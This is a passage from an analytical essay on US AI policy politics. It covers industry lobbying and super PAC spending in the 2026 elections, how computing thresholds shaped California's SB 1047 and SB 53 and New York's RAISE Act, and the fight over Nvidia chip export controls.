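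None of these figures shows how much anyone spent on a particular rule. Federal law requires quarterly reports that list the lobbyists, their pay and the topics they discussed, but the reports can group many topics together. The blogger cainhillier, in *Feeling the Elephant*, examines a report from late 2024, which shows that Microsoft paid a lobbying firm $60,000. A single entry covers AI, cloud computing, supply chains, privacy, government surveillance and the law that protects websites from liability for their users' posts. Other entries cover antitrust and patents. The report doesn't show how much of the $60,000 went to lobbying on AI.

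Searching the reports by keyword doesn't solve the problem. A search for "safety" finds lobbying about children's websites as well as dangerous AI, and before mid-2025 nearly all the filings on "preemption" concerned banks and other financial institutions.

The reports also don't show which side a company took, as Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out. Anthropic and Nvidia both listed export controls in the third quarter, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026). Nvidia sells the chips, and Anthropic funds a group that wants tighter controls on them. Counting both companies' spending as industry opposition would combine money from opposite sides.

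Lobbying reports therefore can't settle whether rules that sound like measurement attract less lobbying than equally expensive rules that sound like politics.

### Who decides what is technical?

Wei and colleagues tried to learn about influence that public records miss. In January and February 2024, they held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes with congressional staff, academics, think-tank experts and funders, mostly in the United States. They showed each interviewee a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which were most relevant to AI.

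| Channel of influence | Interviews that identified it |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: steering which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Influence over academics | 10 |
| Selective release of information | 9 |
| The status of executives and engineers | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |

The interviews contain some of the most direct evidence against technical framing. The former congressional staffer said that companies "prefer to have fights in the … technical weeds", and compared arguing with them to challenging the military over its own statistics. A British policy expert warned that treating a political question as a technocratic one can exclude groups with a stake in the answer. However, Wei and colleagues add that technical discussion can improve a rule, and that a more moderate rule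 is sometimes better.

Most interviewees didn't think regulatory capture had already happened in American AI policy. They mainly worried that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using rules to hold back competitors.

The counts show how many experts considered a channel important, not how often it changed a law. Wei and colleagues did not choose the experts at random, interviewed nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose models, and asked only about harmful influence. Showing the experts a list probably also affected their answers. The low figure for donations is out of date because the interviews took place more than a year before the AI industry set up its main election fund.

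Heinrich's *Beyond formal politics* offers a theory that may explain why agenda-setting came first. "Epistemic business power" is the use of strategic communication to shape what policymakers, experts, journalists and the public believe about which issues, goals and methods deserve political attention. Most lobbying targets an existing proposal, but this influence comes earlier, when people are still deciding what the problem is. Heinrich expects firms to have more of this power when the economy depends heavily on them and when they put more effort into communication. Their success also depends partly on what the public already cares about.

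Heinrich's main case is BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager. It lobbied far less than some older financial giants, but its size drew attention to its ideas about the role of private finance. Heinrich also adds to Culpepper's account of quiet politics by arguing that firms help to create salience, which researchers have mostly treated as a condition that business has to work with.

Applying this to AI is an inference, but a fairly natural one. Suppose a few developers design a test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. They publish papers about it and explain it to congressional staff, and two years later a senator introduces a bill that requires the test. Most of the debate is then about the pass mark, which the developers know more about than anyone else. Few people ask whether companies should train such models at all, or who pays for the harm if the test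 misses something. The senator may believe she chose technical framing to avoid a fight with the industry, but the industry had already decided which questions counted as technical.

Something similar may have happened with voluntary commitments. Experts told Wei and colleagues that developers' own safety policies, and the promises they made to the White House in 2023, were setting the agenda for regulation. Those policies could still be good, but a rule that copied them would meet little opposition mainly because it would change little.

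### Two rival networks

The industry's election spending goes mostly through super PACs, political funds that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, supports candidates who want a single, light-touch national approach to AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) reports that the group has received $125 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, Andreessen Horowitz and that firm's founders. The group pays for advertisements through Think Big, which backs Democrats, and American Mission, which backs Republicans.

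Leading the Future was modelled on Fairshake, a cryptocurrency fund that, with its affiliates, put $133 million into congressional races in 2024 and helped to defeat several critics of the industry. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, soon responded to Leading the Future, which Carson called "the forcing function", by setting up Public First to support candidates who want stricter AI rules. Public First favours transparency requirements for frontier developers and export controls on advanced chips, and it opposes preemption of state laws.

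By September 2026, Public First Action, the network's non-profit arm, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic (Scripps News, 2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic prohibited the use of its money on elections. Koltai's figures show that the non-profit gave about $24 million to its affiliated super PACs. Other donors gave enough to cover that amount, so Anthropic's condition may well have held. But when one donor pays for a group's other work, the group can spend more of everyone else's money on campaigns.

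Supporters of stricter AI rules outspent their opponents in the primaries. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a non-profit that campaigns for AI safety, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", but this isn't true of the elections.

### The contest over Alex Bores

Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act, a state safety law for the largest AI developers. In 2026, he ran in the Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. Think Big spent $8.3 million against him, and a super PAC in the Public First network spent about $15 million supporting him, according to UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. Other tallies of the support are nearer $13 million. On 23 June, Bores lost to Micah Lasher, 35% to 39%.

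The industry claimed a victory, but it is hard to say what its money achieved. Bores lost even though his supporters in the AI world outspent his opponents there by several million dollars. Lasher also had the support of the governor, the retiring incumbent and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg, and HR NEWS reports that a Bloomberg-backed super PAC spent another $10 million on him. The margin was four points, so any one of these could have decided the race.

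The attack may even have helped Bores, because it let him run as the candidate the AI industry feared. He told Sledge that the spending "served to elevate the issue of AI". Leading the Future also lost some support because of the attack. According to NDTV Profit, Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation after many OpenAI employees objected, and Ron Conway, the fund's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again. This fits Schattschneider's account of conflict, since the attack drew in people who had previously ignored the dispute.

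### Why the totals differ

News reports give very different figures for the two networks because they count different things.

| What the figure counts | Leading the Future's side | Public First's side | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money raised by September | $125 million | $80 million | Scripps News |
| All midterm spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million | NDTV Profit |
| Spending on federal primaries | About $26 million | $32.1 million | UA.News |
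| Spending on federal general elections, to 20 October | About $8 million | $6.9 million | UA.News |

If a donor gives $10 million to one fund, which passes $8 million to a second fund, which buys $6 million of advertisements, each figure is correct, but adding them would count some of the money three times. The wider totals may also include staff, polling and races for state office. For example, Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who was running for governor of Florida.

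The last two rows of the table add up to $73 million, but UA.News, summarising an analysis by CNBC, gives a total of $78.5 million. Sledge counts $50.7 million in the primaries, about $7 million less than CNBC, possibly because CNBC included groups outside the two networks. The $63 million is Public First's own figure.

The public records also don't always show who ultimately received the money. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026), a watchdog alleges that Think Big and American Mission each sent more than 90% of their spending to two Delaware companies whose official addresses are mail centres.

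### What the November results can show

Leading the Future backed 48 congressional candidates, of whom 41 had won and two were in undecided races when NDTV Profit published its count. Public First backed 17, 10 of whom won. These success rates are weak evidence of influence, because Leading the Future mostly chose safe seats, where its candidates were likely to win anyway.

The network's riskier choices did badly. Senator Darline Graham, a South Carolina Republican, lost in a state that Donald Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Leading the Future and a closely linked super PAC had spent between $4.1 million and $4.8 million supporting her, depending on the report. Two Republican House candidates in Montana and North Carolina also lost, although the network had spent more than $500,000 supporting each of them.

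These defeats don't prove that voters rejected the AI industry, because Democrats gained almost everywhere. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes strong national headwinds against Republicans. The swing to Democrats can also explain much of Public First's record. Its Democrats did better than its Republicans, several of whom lost, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote major state AI laws in California and Colorado, both won seats in the House, but they are Democrats, so the swing may have helped them too. A fairer test would compare candidates of the same party in similar districts, with and without AI money.

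Both networks largely withdrew after the primaries. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general-election races, and the campaign finance experts he interviewed thought the networks had realised how unpopular AI was. Leading the Future said that primaries are a better place to make a candidate known and to shape the candidate's views on AI, and both explanations could be true.

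Winning candidates also do not always agree with their donors. After the election, Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of Leading the Future's main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails on AI. Donalds came out in favour of state regulation that the fund's donors oppose. But the fund may not need loyal allies. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 reluctant senators are enough to stop a bill.

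### Advertisements that left out AI

Koltai examined more than 300 online video ad campaigns and found that they often didn't mention AI, so most voters would not have learned about this dispute from them. Leading the Future funded one that praised McAdams because he "fought back against MAGA", and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Public First's affiliates also praised candidates of both parties in terms that suited each party's voters.

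Leading the Future had planned this from the start. The Los Angeles Times reported in early 2026 that the group's advertisements would be about subjects such as the economy and immigration, as the cryptocurrency industry's advertisements had been in 2024. The group attacked Bores over his former job at Palantir, a data company that works for the immigration authorities. Bores replied that he had left because of that work.

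A campaign consultant would probably recommend the same approach for a popular cause, since voters care more about prices than about software, so the approach doesn't show that the industry was hiding an unpopular one. Two networks spent tens of millions of dollars because of a disagreement over AI rules without telling most voters what the rules were, so quiet politics can evidently continue during a heavily publicised election.

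When industry groups did talk about AI, they rarely discussed technical details. Build American AI, a non-profit linked to Leading the Future, gave social media influencers sample lines about China taking American jobs and children's data (Tech Oversight Project, 2026, reprinting a WIRED article). Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* reports that more than 80 influencers probably took money to promote articles, some of which defended chip sales to China or attacked "AI doomers". Most posts didn't disclose a sponsor, so it is unclear who paid for them.

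Opponents of AI rules also used ideological language about the people behind them. Hunt said Leading the Future wanted to protect consumers "without ceding America's technological future to extreme ideological gatekeepers". The fund's leaders have warned against "demagoguery". This language describes campaigners and politicians, so rewriting a bill in terms of testing instead of rights would give opponents no reason to stop using it. The industry calls its own proposal a "national framework". The name sounds neutral, but the proposal would settle a contested question about the powers of the states.

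Democrats answered with ideological framing of their own. Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026) found advertisements about holding technology companies to account in 136 federal and state governors' races, compared with two advertisements that mentioned Big Tech between 2020 and 2024. The group campaigns against those companies, and many of the advertisements it counted were mainly about data centres or the cost of living. One advertisement attacked a North Carolina Republican for having an AI super PAC's support, so the industry's money had become an election issue.

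### Whom could technical framing deter?

There is no sign that technical language deters professional lobbyists. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI lobbied on cybersecurity assessments of frontier models and on ways to oversee AI safety, which are among the most technical topics in AI policy. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees said that companies tried to weaken the EU AI Act by pushing for higher compute thresholds.

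Reading the bills is also cheap. Members of the current Congress have introduced at least 99 AI-related bills. Anthropic's lobbying budget for that quarter works out to about $21,000 per bill, more than enough to pay a lawyer to read each one.

This shows that technical rules attract lobbying, but they might attract more if they were described differently. OpenAI might have spent twice as much, for example, if the same proposals had been framed as a matter of corporate power. Bores's case is also inconclusive. He wrote the RAISE Act, a fairly technical law, and still became the industry's first target, but Leading the Future may have chosen him because he was running for an open seat in a famous city.

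Technical framing might be better at deterring groups that respond to principles and symbols. The Idaho Freedom Foundation's support for the bail software law may be an example, though the bill's substance had changed as well as its wording. Small businesses without lawyers may also overlook a technical bill, unless they belong to a trade body that reads it for them.

The public is the group most likely to stay out of the debate, and this affects which threats legislators have to weigh. Doug Calidas, who works for a group that wants tougher AI rules, said in early 2026 that members of both parties were scared of another Fairshake. After the election, Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, predicted that members would be "much more frightened" of being on the wrong side of voters. But legislators have reason to fear voters only over rules that voters have heard of. A super PAC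 can punish a legislator for supporting even an obscure rule, because its advertisements can be about a different issue, such as immigration.

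## How have compute rules fared?

Some compute rules have drawn public controversy, though they ought to be the easiest AI rules to pass quietly. When California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill with a computing threshold, Kohler (2024) wrote in *All Eyes on Sacramento* that no other state effort on AI had caused as much discussion and controversy. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. California and New York later enacted laws with the same threshold and lighter duties. Controls on AI chips are even more technical, and Nvidia had considerable success in loosening them until a scandal in late 2026 made its sales to China front-page news.

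### How a number decides who is regulated

A developer can estimate how much computation a training run will need before starting it. The usual formula is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

*C* is the computation in FLOP, *N* is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers), and *D* is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. For each token, the model multiplies every parameter by some value and adds the result to a total, which is two operations per parameter. The training software then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more.

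Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The estimate is therefore

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta trained its model with more compute than the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, but less than the 10^26 threshold in President Biden's executive order and the Californian and New York laws. It would have exceeded the higher threshold by training the same model on about 41 trillion tokens.

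The formula covers only the main training run, and laws differ in what else they count. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article that broadly supports thresholds, notes that no agreed standard exists for measuring training computation. Suppose a company uses 9 × 10^25 operations in the main run and another 2 × 10^25 to fine-tune the model (train it further for particular purposes). The total is 1.1 × 10^26, but the model is covered only if the law counts both stages. Few voters would notice that choice, but it could decide whether a company has to comply.

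The article gives practical reasons to use computation as a trigger for regulation. Every developer needs it, officials can check it afterwards, and the largest runs cost so much that a high threshold spares universities and small companies.

The choice of threshold is still political because it partly determines who opposes the rule. A threshold of 10^22 would give many university laboratories a reason to object. A threshold higher than any developer plans to reach would bind nobody, so it would presumably meet little resistance. However, SB 1047 also attracted many opponents whom it didn't directly regulate.

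### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final version covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. A version fine-tuned by another company counted as a new covered model only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

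The cost condition would have narrowed the law over time. If a training run cost $120 million in 2024 and the price of computation then halved, an identical run would cost $60 million, and its developer would have no duties under the law.

Developers of covered models had to take reasonable care to avoid causing or enabling a "critical harm", such as an attack with biological weapons or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Kohler's account of the bill includes several more specific duties:

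- write a safety plan, publish a redacted copy and give the attorney general access to it
- protect the model against theft and misuse
- keep the ability to shut down any covered model under the developer's control
- assess, before using or releasing the model, whether it could cause or enable a critical harm
- hire an outside auditor every year
- report safety incidents

The bill also protected employees who reported dangers, and required operators of large computing clusters to find out who their customers were.

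California's vetoed AI safety bill could have made developers liable if models they directly controlled caused harm or imminent threats to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The attorney general could have sought damages and court orders. Penalties could have reached 10% of the cost of the model's training computation for a first violation and 30% for later ones, or $10 million and $30 million if that computation cost $100 million.

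### Amendments that did not end the opposition

Earlier versions of the bill were stricter. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) describes a March version that created a state body to oversee model development. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that developers would have to make a "positive safety determination" before they began training (CalChamber, 2024).

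Wiener later replaced the proposed agency with a nine-member board and gave most enforcement to the attorney general. He also removed criminal penalties for perjury, limited what the state could do before a harm occurred, and changed the required standard from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care". Open-source developers had worried that they would have to shut down copies they no longer controlled, so he limited the shutdown duty to models in the developer's control.

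Anthropic had suggested some of these changes and then gave the bill measured support, but Google, Meta and OpenAI still opposed it. Fortune (2024) reports that OpenAI sent a letter against the bill in August, the month Wiener amended it in response to the industry's criticism. Wilson's scheme predicts that lobbying will fall when legislators cut a rule's cost. Most of the large developers kept lobbying anyway, perhaps because the remaining duties were still expensive or because the companies expected to win.

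The legislature passed the bill in late August. FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* lists 48 Assembly votes in favour, including two from Republicans, Marie Waldron and Devon Mathis. The most damaging disagreement was among Democrats. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House, and Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, both opposed the bill.

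### Both sides used technical and ideological arguments

Supporters mostly presented SB 1047 as a modest precaution. Anthropic said its work with experts in biological and cyber threats suggested that serious misuse could occur in as little as one to three years. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, called the bill "a bare minimum for effective regulation" and stressed that it let developers design their own safety plans. This framing was largely technical, but the dispute still drew public attention.

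Some of the opposition was technical too. Lofgren wrote that the requirements were premature because AI safety was an "underdeveloped science", and that the bill dealt with hypothetical risks instead of demonstrable ones such as discrimination and deepfakes. OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle national security risks.

Other opponents talked about innovation, jobs and who should control AI. OpenAI claimed that companies would leave California. Eight Democratic members of Congress told Newsom they were worried about the state's "innovation economy", according to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry. The institute argues that the fight over SB 1047 opened the way for later attempts to set regulation against innovation. It also points out that OpenAI lobbied against the bill only fifteen months after its chief executive, Sam Altman, told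 Congress that regulation was essential.

Pelosi used hostility to large technology companies against a bill that regulated only the largest developers. After the veto, she thanked Newsom for enabling "small entrepreneurs and academia — not big tech — to dominate" (Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024)). Supporters could point to the $100 million threshold in reply, but her concern had some basis, because many small companies build products on models that large developers publish. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued that these companies would hesitate to do so if a model could be shut down, and that universities would also suffer.

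A company far below the threshold could still be worse off if a developer above it stopped publishing its models. The threshold determined who had legal duties, but the wider opposition depended on who used the regulated companies' models, who had invested in those companies and who feared that the rules would later cover them too.

### Why Newsom vetoed it

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, and his main stated objection was to the threshold. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) asked whether regulation should depend on a model's cost and computation or on its actual risks. He warned that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so a law covering only the largest could give the public "a false sense of security".

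He also objected that the bill ignored how people used a model. A large model would face strict standards even when it performed basic tasks, while a smaller one making critical decisions or handling sensitive data would face none. He wanted rules that were based on evidence about how AI was developing and could change as it did.

Newsom rejected two of the opponents' broader arguments. He agreed with Wiener that the state shouldn't wait for a catastrophe, and he said a California-only law might be justified if Congress did nothing. His veto message contains almost no ideological language. The computing threshold gave him a technical reason to reject the bill, even though supporters could present it as narrow and objective.

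It is hard to know how much that reason mattered. If smaller models could be equally dangerous, one obvious remedy was to cover them too, but Newsom also feared that regulation would hold back innovation. The AI Now Institute attributes the veto to immense pressure. A year later, he signed a law that had the same threshold of 10^26 operations and also ignored how people used the models, so the threshold can't have been an absolute obstacle for him.

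### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Newsom signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act in June, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to amend it. The table compares SB 1047's final text with SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
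| Money threshold | Training cost above $100 million | Revenue above $500 million for the main duties | Revenue above $500 million for the main duties |
| Safety plan | Yes, with a redacted version published | Yes, with a redacted version published | Yes, with a redacted version published |
| General duty to take care against critical harm | Yes | No | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
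| Ability to shut models down | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| New protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Highest penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Result | Vetoed | In force since January 2026 | Due to take effect in January 2027 |

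All three use the same threshold to decide which models to cover. The two later laws mainly require large developers to publish their plans, follow them and tell the state when something goes wrong. A developer can break these laws by ignoring its own plan or lying about its risks, but neither law sets a general standard of care that the plan must meet.

SB 1047 would also have allowed much larger penalties than SB 53. A company that spent $500 million on training compute could have faced a $50 million penalty for a first violation, while SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

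### Why did the later laws pass?

Framing alone can't explain the change. SB 53 emphasised transparency more than SB 1047 had, but supporters presented both as measures focused on severe risks, and both relied on a computing threshold. The transparency language was also accurate, because Wiener had removed most of the duties that went beyond transparency.

The RAISE Act provides a closer comparison because its author and basic purpose stayed the same while its contents changed. The version the legislature passed would have banned developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and would have allowed penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amendments removed the ban and cut the penalties by 90%. Hochul accepted the weaker version, which suggests that the content of the duties mattered more to her than their presentation.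 One law isn't enough to establish this, and the amendments also brought New York's rules closer to California's, so she may have valued consistency for its own sake.

The expert report that Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047 probably helped SB 53 become law in California. Li, who had opposed SB 1047, was one of the report's three leaders. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, recommended greater transparency, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents. It treated training compute as a useful threshold that works best alongside other measures. Wiener could then present SB 53 as carrying out the report's advice, and Newsom could sign it without appearing to contradict his veto.

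But the report also recommended checks by outside experts, and SB 53 does not require developers to hire auditors. A July 2025 draft would have required audits from 2030, but legislators dropped the provision before the final vote. The report seems to have made its cheaper recommendations easier to adopt, but helped less with the expensive ones. New York enacted its law without commissioning a comparable report, though the law's final text is based heavily on California's.

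Industry positions also changed. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. OpenAI asked Newsom to let companies comply through federal or European arrangements, a milder response than its campaign against SB 1047. The California Chamber of Commerce continued to object. By then, the largest developers had published their own safety policies, so much of SB 53 required them to continue what they were already doing. Their softer position may have made Newsom more willing to sign, but the bill's weaker duties probably led them to soften it.

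The lighter duties are therefore the best single explanation for both laws, though the expert report also helped in California. They came too late to spare the RAISE Act's author, Alex Bores, whom the industry's super PAC had targeted while the stronger version was awaiting Hochul's decision.

### Chip controls and the diffusion rule

Chip controls regulate computation before anyone trains a model. Companies must apply to the Commerce Department for a licence to export certain advanced chips, and the department sets the performance thresholds that determine which chips need one.

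These limits encourage companies to design products that fall just below them. The Biden administration's October 2022 controls restricted chips based on both how fast they processed data and how fast they exchanged it with other chips. Nvidia reduced the exchange speed and sold the resulting chips, the A800 and H800, to China. A year later, the Commerce Department changed the criteria to cover them. The dispute was over technical details that Nvidia's engineers understood but most voters could not have followed.

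The Biden administration issued its most ambitious chip rule, the AI diffusion rule, in January 2025, a week before it left office. The rule sorted countries into three groups. The United States and 18 close allies could buy chips with few restrictions, most other countries faced limits on how many they could buy, and countries under an American arms embargo, including China, remained largely shut out. The rule also controlled exports of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

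The rule restricted chip sales even to friendly countries, so it threatened a much larger market than the existing controls on China did. Nvidia called it a threat to American innovation and leadership. Anthropic supported the rule but proposed changes, and warned about chip smuggling. Nvidia dismissed some of the smuggling stories as "tall tales".

In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The Commerce Department said the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with countries placed in the middle group. The rule's many performance figures and quotas did not visibly protect it. Its timing also hurt it, because the new president had no commitment to a policy his predecessor had issued in his last week in office.

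The new administration kept the ban on selling China the most advanced chips but gradually allowed more sales of less advanced ones. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, it agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a powerful chip from the generation before Nvidia's Blackwell line.

That same winter, Nvidia also defeated the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American companies the chance to buy advanced chips before they went to China. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia led a successful lobbying effort, with White House support, to remove the measure from the annual defence bill. Jim Banks, the Republican senator who championed the act, later told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight it.

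The $5 million is Banks's figure. Even if he is right, it was a small sum for Nvidia, whose sales of less advanced chips to China and the surrounding region brought in $2.4 billion in the three months to October 2026. At that rate, those sales would bring in $5 million in about five hours.

This is close to what Culpepper would predict. The subject was complex, one company had a lot at stake, and members of Congress had little reason to expect voters to punish them for dropping an amendment. Nvidia's customers also had reasons to be cautious about opposing the company. The Information's *How Nvidia Uses Its Soft Power to Influence Customers and Shape Policy* describes how, after a news story about OpenAI's changing position, a researcher there asked colleagues what the company's policy on chip exports was.

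### Nvidia under scrutiny

On 29 October 2026, the New York Times reported that American intelligence officials considered a former executive of Megaspeed, a data centre company based in Singapore, to be a Chinese intelligence asset. The executive had close ties to Huang. Megaspeed was a major Nvidia customer and already faced allegations that it had helped supply restricted chips to China.

The story soon widened to include the government's own decisions. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes licensing records showing that Commerce had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers by May. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia said it had since halted its H200 shipments. Huang resigned on 12 November, and the board reinstated him 11 days later after President Trump lobbied its members directly.

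In the same month, the Commerce Department issued a rule restricting Chinese developers' access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, and added Megaspeed and six other companies to a list that restricts American exports to them. House leaders of both parties supported adding chip restrictions to the defence bill.

When Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, senators treated chip exports mostly as a matter of patriotism and national security, not as a technical question. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, saying that profit would "never come before patriotism". Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, accused Huang of endangering national security to increase Nvidia's profits. She wanted strict regulation of AI generally, but said that people who disagreed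 could still oppose helping the Chinese military.

National security united the parties here, though it is a contested value in many disputes. Scott could support tighter controls while defending American power and free enterprise, and Warren could support them while criticising corporate greed. The issue drew emotional language and intense attention but didn't become a partisan fight.

Nvidia's position changed too. Huang told the senators he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that the company had followed the rules (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). An industry group that included Nvidia had previously said that tracking chips was untested and possibly infeasible. Shortly before the hearing, Nvidia announced that foreign companies renting out its chips would have to install software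 that verifies the chips' location. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia introduced the tool in 2025 and that it already covered more than 100,000 chips. Either the engineering problems were easier than the industry group had suggested, or political pressure made Nvidia more willing to solve them.

### What is in the defence bill?

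Unnamed people told Eastland that by early December, Scott and the House and Senate leaders had agreed to put three chip measures in the final National Defense Authorization Act. The text was not yet public and Congress had not voted on it, so this account is provisional.

- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would also try to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips remotely in overseas data centres.
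- The Chip Security Act would direct Commerce to require a way to track advanced chips sent abroad or monitor stocks of them.
- The Match Act would restrict sales to China of the machines that make chips, after a period of negotiation with allied governments.

The AI Overwatch Act has changed a good deal. According to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, the introduced version gave Congress 30 days to block certain export licences, and a House committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2 in January. Lau and colleagues describe a November draft that would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips. The January vote therefore shows broad support for tighter chip export controls, but not necessarily for the ban in the defence bill.

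It also shows that much of this support existed before the November scandal. Publicity may have mattered mainly because it got party leaders to include the measures in a bill that Congress passes every year. This is roughly what Schattschneider would expect, since supporters of tighter controls had lost in private in 2025 and did better once more people were watching. But events drew that audience much more than the supporters' choice of words did.

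Other causes are possible. The licensing records gave legislators new information, and the scandal damaged Huang's credibility. Republicans could also support the ban without directly contradicting the president, because Trump had repeatedly said that China should not get Blackwell chips. No poll isolates how much weight voters gave to chip exports, so the evidence of public salience is mostly news coverage and politicians' reactions to it.

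Nvidia's allies could still argue against the chip measures without defending sales to China. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026) urges Congress to protect American technology without harming the AI chip industry. The word "clean" makes leaving out the chip measures sound like good legislative practice.

Equipment makers also won a concession while Nvidia was getting most of the attention. An earlier version of the Match Act would have banned companies such as ASML, a Dutch manufacturer, from servicing some machines already in China. Under the reported final version, they can do so with American permission. Even when an issue is highly salient, companies may be able to negotiate quietly over provisions that few people are following.

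### Do computing thresholds age badly?

Any fixed computing threshold will become less accurate as AI develops, and it can end up covering too many companies or too few. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that the computation used for notable models grew four to five times a year between 2010 and May 2024. If a company's largest run uses 2 × 10^25 operations and its runs grow fourfold each year, it will pass a threshold of 10^26 in the second year. The threshold would then cover companies it may not have been meant for, possibly including some whose models were no longer unusually capable.

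Better algorithms have the opposite effect. The article cites research that found algorithmic progress to be equivalent to doubling computation about every nine months. At that rate, after three years a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using roughly 6 × 10^24, a sixteenth as many. The newer model could be as dangerous as the older one and still be exempt.

The amount of computation used to train a model was always an imperfect guide to its danger. A model's average error falls fairly smoothly as computation increases, but its practical abilities can appear suddenly. Early versions of GPT-3, for example, were almost useless at arithmetic until training reached about 2 × 10^22 operations. Some researchers think such jumps result from how people measure ability, since a test that gives no credit for nearly correct answers can hide gradual progress. Even if they are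 right, training computation alone doesn't show how risky a model is.

Defenders reply that a threshold should be only a first filter. The article recommends using it to choose which models to examine more closely, providing a way to update it, and leaving judgements about risk to later tests. If a harmless model exceeds the threshold, its developer has to do some unnecessary paperwork or testing, and regulators can then leave it alone. This is a good answer when exceeding the threshold has modest consequences, as under SB 53, but a weaker one when it brings heavy liability or a ban.

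The reply also works better for harmless models above the threshold than for dangerous models below it. A regulator can excuse a harmless model after a closer look, but the filter gives the regulator no reason to look at models below the threshold. Newsom was right about this problem, though SB 53 has it too. A lower threshold would catch more of these dangerous models, but it would also give more companies a reason to oppose it.

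Someone also has to keep the compute threshold up to date. SB 1047 would have given that job to a state agency, which could have acted faster than the legislature but might have faced private lobbying for a higher threshold while very few voters were watching. Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology recommends changes and legislators decide whether to make them. This makes it harder to change the threshold without public notice, but an outdated threshold can stay in force until legislators find time to change it.

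## How have evaluation rules fared?

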